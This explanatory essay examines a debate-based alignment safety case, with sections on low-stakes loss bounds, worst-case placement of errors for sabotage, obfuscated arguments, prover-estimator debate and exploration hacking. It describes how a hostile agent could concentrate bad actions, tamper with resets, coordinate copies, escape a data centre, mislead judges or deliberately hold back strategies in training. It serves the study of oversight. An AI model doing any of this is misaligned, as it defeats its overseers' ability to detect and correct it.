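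A full debate would explore every argument and counterargument, which would take far too much work. The second claim therefore requires that short debates give nearly the same answers as the full one and that the full one is mostly right. Buhl and colleagues see several ways for the full debate to go wrong. A debater could define a term differently in different branches, and a judge who sees only the end of each branch might not notice. Some good research decisions rest on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but shared biases won't.

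### What one decision can cost

The third claim relies on retraining during use. The systems debate every action the agent takes, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. This also addresses a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because its actions in use are part of its training. But the agent can still act badly between updates.

Christiano, who also worked on the backdoor game, described in 2021 when this is acceptable. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions can do much damage. His condition uses three quantities:

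- ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, assuming the agent behaves well afterwards.
- k is the delay before retraining, measured in decisions.
- T is the total number of decisions.

If the training objective is perfect, the total loss compared with a well-behaved agent should be at most a constant times ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). The square root comes from the theory of learners that adjust a little after each example. If the adjustments have size η, adapting slowly adds loss on the order of 1/η, and overreacting to single examples adds loss on the order of ηT. Setting η to 1/√T makes both about √T. The proof requires a convex loss function, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them but doesn't prove one.

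Suppose a bad decision wastes at most $100 of computing time, the delay is 50 decisions, and the constant is 1:

| Decisions | Limit on the total loss | Limit per decision | Loss if every decision is as bad as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $250,000 | $100 | $250,000 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $50 | $1 million |
| 1 million | $5 million | $5 | $100 million |

The limit says nothing useful until T exceeds k², or 2,500 decisions. After that, the average loss keeps falling.

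To account for an imperfect objective, Buhl and colleagues add a second term to the bound, making it O(ρk√T + ρε′T). If debate training leaves 0.1% of decisions wrong, this term adds $100,000 over a million decisions. The term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, so the bound on the average loss never falls below 10 cents per decision.

The same formula gives little assurance in a high-stakes situation. If one decision can let the agent escape from the data centre, ρ is the harm caused by the escape, and retraining comes too late to prevent it.

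### Where the wrong actions fall

Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors the debates would miss, so they treat each one as if a fully hostile agent had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that add up to successful sabotage. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and Z is 5, because the agent has to falsify one result and four records that would expose it.

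If errors were random and independent, five particular actions would all be wrong with probability ε^5. With ε = 0.1%, that is 10^(−15). Even if a million different sets of five wrong actions could each cause sabotage, it would happen by accident in at most one run in a billion.

A hostile agent makes its errors where they count. With ε = 0.1%, it has ten bad actions per run and needs only five. If the limit held in every single run, any ε below Z/10,000, or 0.05%, would make sabotage impossible. But a limit on the average error rate lets the agent behave perfectly in most runs and save its errors for a few. Markov's inequality then limits the share of runs with five or more errors to 10,000ε/5:

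| Error rate ε | Average errors per run | Chance that five particular actions are wrong, if errors are random | Largest possible share of sabotaged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10^(−15) | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10^(−20) | 20% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01 | 10^(−30) | 0.2% |

Assuming the worst about each error makes the argument much safer, because nobody has to predict what the agent wants. But it requires a much smaller ε.

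The calculation also depends on keeping the runs separate. At 0.01 errors per run, an agent that could spread sabotage over many runs would accumulate five errors in 500 runs. Resetting the data centre should prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating. The agent may also find ways to do the same damage with fewer bad actions as retraining makes it more capable.

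### Spot checks of a long argument

According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a complete argument for an AI's answer, written in steps that a person can judge, can be far too long for the AI to produce, even when its own computation was short. So the simpler plan of having the AI write out the whole argument and checking some of the steps at random would not always work.

Random checks would also miss most isolated flaws. Suppose the argument has 2^20 (about a million) steps, all of which must hold, and one is wrong. As with one bad input among N, 1,000 random checks have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw.

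A debate can narrow an argument of about a million steps to the flawed one in 20 splits. The first debater splits the argument into two halves and defends both, and the opponent picks the half with the flaw. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left, which the judge reads. The opponent has to know where the flaw is, because picking halves at random would reach it in only one debate in a million. Random refuters are effective when an argument has been translated into suitable polynomials, but nobody has done that for this argument.

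### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, an honest debater can use a primality test to show that a 600-digit number is composite without finding a factor. A dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none from X upwards. At least one of those two claims is false, but identifying which would help to factor the number, and no known method does so in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and the honest debater can only guess which part contains a factor.

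Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater uses this subclaim to support the answer, then supports it in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

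The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones. Two honest arguments in the experiments already had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been worked out. The debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. That difference matters because if 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%.

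Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, so the argument must be either short or robust enough to survive a few flaws. If a conclusion fails only when at least 1% of the steps are wrong, checking 299 random steps will find a flaw in a failed argument with 95% probability. This minimum error rate is a gap like the one in Freivalds' check, where a wrong matrix product fails at least half of the possible random tests.

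### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover–estimator debate removes the need to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, supports her claim with q subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns each a probability of being true. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then supports it with new subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to those. If the new probabilities imply a change to the original one in the direction she predicted, she gains points in proportion to the change, but if they imply a change in the other direction, she loses points. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

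Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can find it. Bob says that exactly one is false and all ten are equally suspect, which gives her main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%. The subclaim she picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by at most one percentage point. Alice gains very little unless she can show where Bob is wrong.

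Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can keep her average gains from false answers low with a limited amount of extra computation. But they construct Bob using the right answers at every step, so the proof shows that he exists, not how to train him. The limit on his computation also contains the factor q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten.

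An honest Alice needs a stable argument, one that doesn't depend too precisely on the probabilities of its subclaims. Let s be the stability number, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues write as ρ. Stability requires that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most sε, however the errors are correlated.

For example, suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the twelve do. The conclusion fails if two of the eight are wrong. If the two are chosen at random, each of the eight is wrong with probability 1/4, yet the conclusion always fails, so s is 4. For a proof in which all twelve steps must hold, s is 12, because an adversary can make one randomly chosen step wrong every time.

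If a debate picks one of q subclaims at random in each of d rounds, it catches a single flaw about once in q^d attempts. Prover–estimator debate gives a useful training signal after about s^d attempts, where s is smaller than q if the argument is stable, meaning that it doesn't depend on every step being right. With twelve subclaims per round, six rounds and s = 4, this reduces the number of attempts from about 3 million to 4,096. If every step must hold, s equals q and there is no advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

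Without stability, the protocol may reject a true answer, which makes the system less useful. It still doesn't reward false answers, so instability doesn't make the system unsafe.

The second claim of the safety case rests on a demanding guarantee. With s = 4 and six rounds, it limits wrong answers to 5% only if Alice can find a stable argument, and knows the right answer to every subclaim in it, on all but about one question in 1.6 million. The proof may require more than is necessary, but a 5% error rate is still far too high to protect against well-placed sabotage.

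Buhl and colleagues relied on this protocol before its publication. The first public proof had an error in its definition of stability. Three additional authors found and corrected the error, and the revised paper dates from July 2026. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She doubted that the protocol solves the examples from 2020, in which honest arguments are also long and fragile.

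Experiments haven't settled how often the problem arises. Buhl and colleagues cite studies in which debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Debate didn't have this benefit when judges and debaters had much the same information, which is closer to judging a superhuman researcher. Most of these studies used one reading-comprehension data set and debates with few levels. Irving, replying to Barnes, said that experiments since the original paper had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

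### Repeating the debate on the final paper

The developers check the agent's final paper more thoroughly than its other actions. They train a version of the model to assess that paper, run n debates about it, and use the paper only if it passes all of them.

Repeating the debate works well against random mistakes. If each debate independently passes a false paper with probability 10%, the probability that five debates all pass it is 0.001%. But suppose 1% of false papers exploit a misconception that every judge shares, so they pass every debate. The chance that a false paper passes is then 10.9% after one debate, 1.001% after five, and still 1% after fifty. An agent that knows the misconception can exploit it in every paper it writes, so 100% of its false papers can pass however many debates are run.

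Freivalds' check doesn't have this weakness, because its bound holds for every wrong matrix. The theorem about prover–estimator debate holds only on average over questions, and fresh debates about one paper can all fail for the same reason.

Running more debates also means rejecting more good papers. If an honest paper fails each debate with probability 2%, it passes all five of five debates 90% of the time, but all fifty of fifty only 36%.

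Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper can mislead without containing a false statement, and that debates about whether its claims are true might miss this. Debating each action the agent takes while preparing the paper should help somewhat, but small, individually harmless choices could still add up to a misleading result.

### Models that hold back in training

The first claim fails if a debater deliberately avoids strategies that would earn high rewards, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never point out a certain kind of flaw. Rewards would level off just as they would if both debaters were playing their best, so the developers would see nothing unusual.

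The safety case therefore needs evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob with methods that force him to try new strategies. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob probably had little left to discover. But a failed search is weak evidence if a better strategy is hard to find, as with attacks on KataGo. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get robust evidence and call this a major gap.

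A critic commenting on the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* thinks this gap contains most of the original problem. A model might know a password that anyone could check but that training would almost never find by chance. Guaranteeing that the model reveals it would amount to guaranteeing that the model shares everything it knows that people can verify. The critic still expects debate to be useful at some levels of capability, where ordinary methods may be enough to deal with exploration hacking.

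Buhl and colleagues say their third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes situations. They hope some important work, such as early AI research on making later systems safe, can still be done under low-stakes conditions. For riskier uses, they suggest having the agent propose many actions, which are debated before it carries one out. This could lower the chance that a harmful action gets through, but in a high-stakes situation a single harmful action may be enough to cause serious damage.
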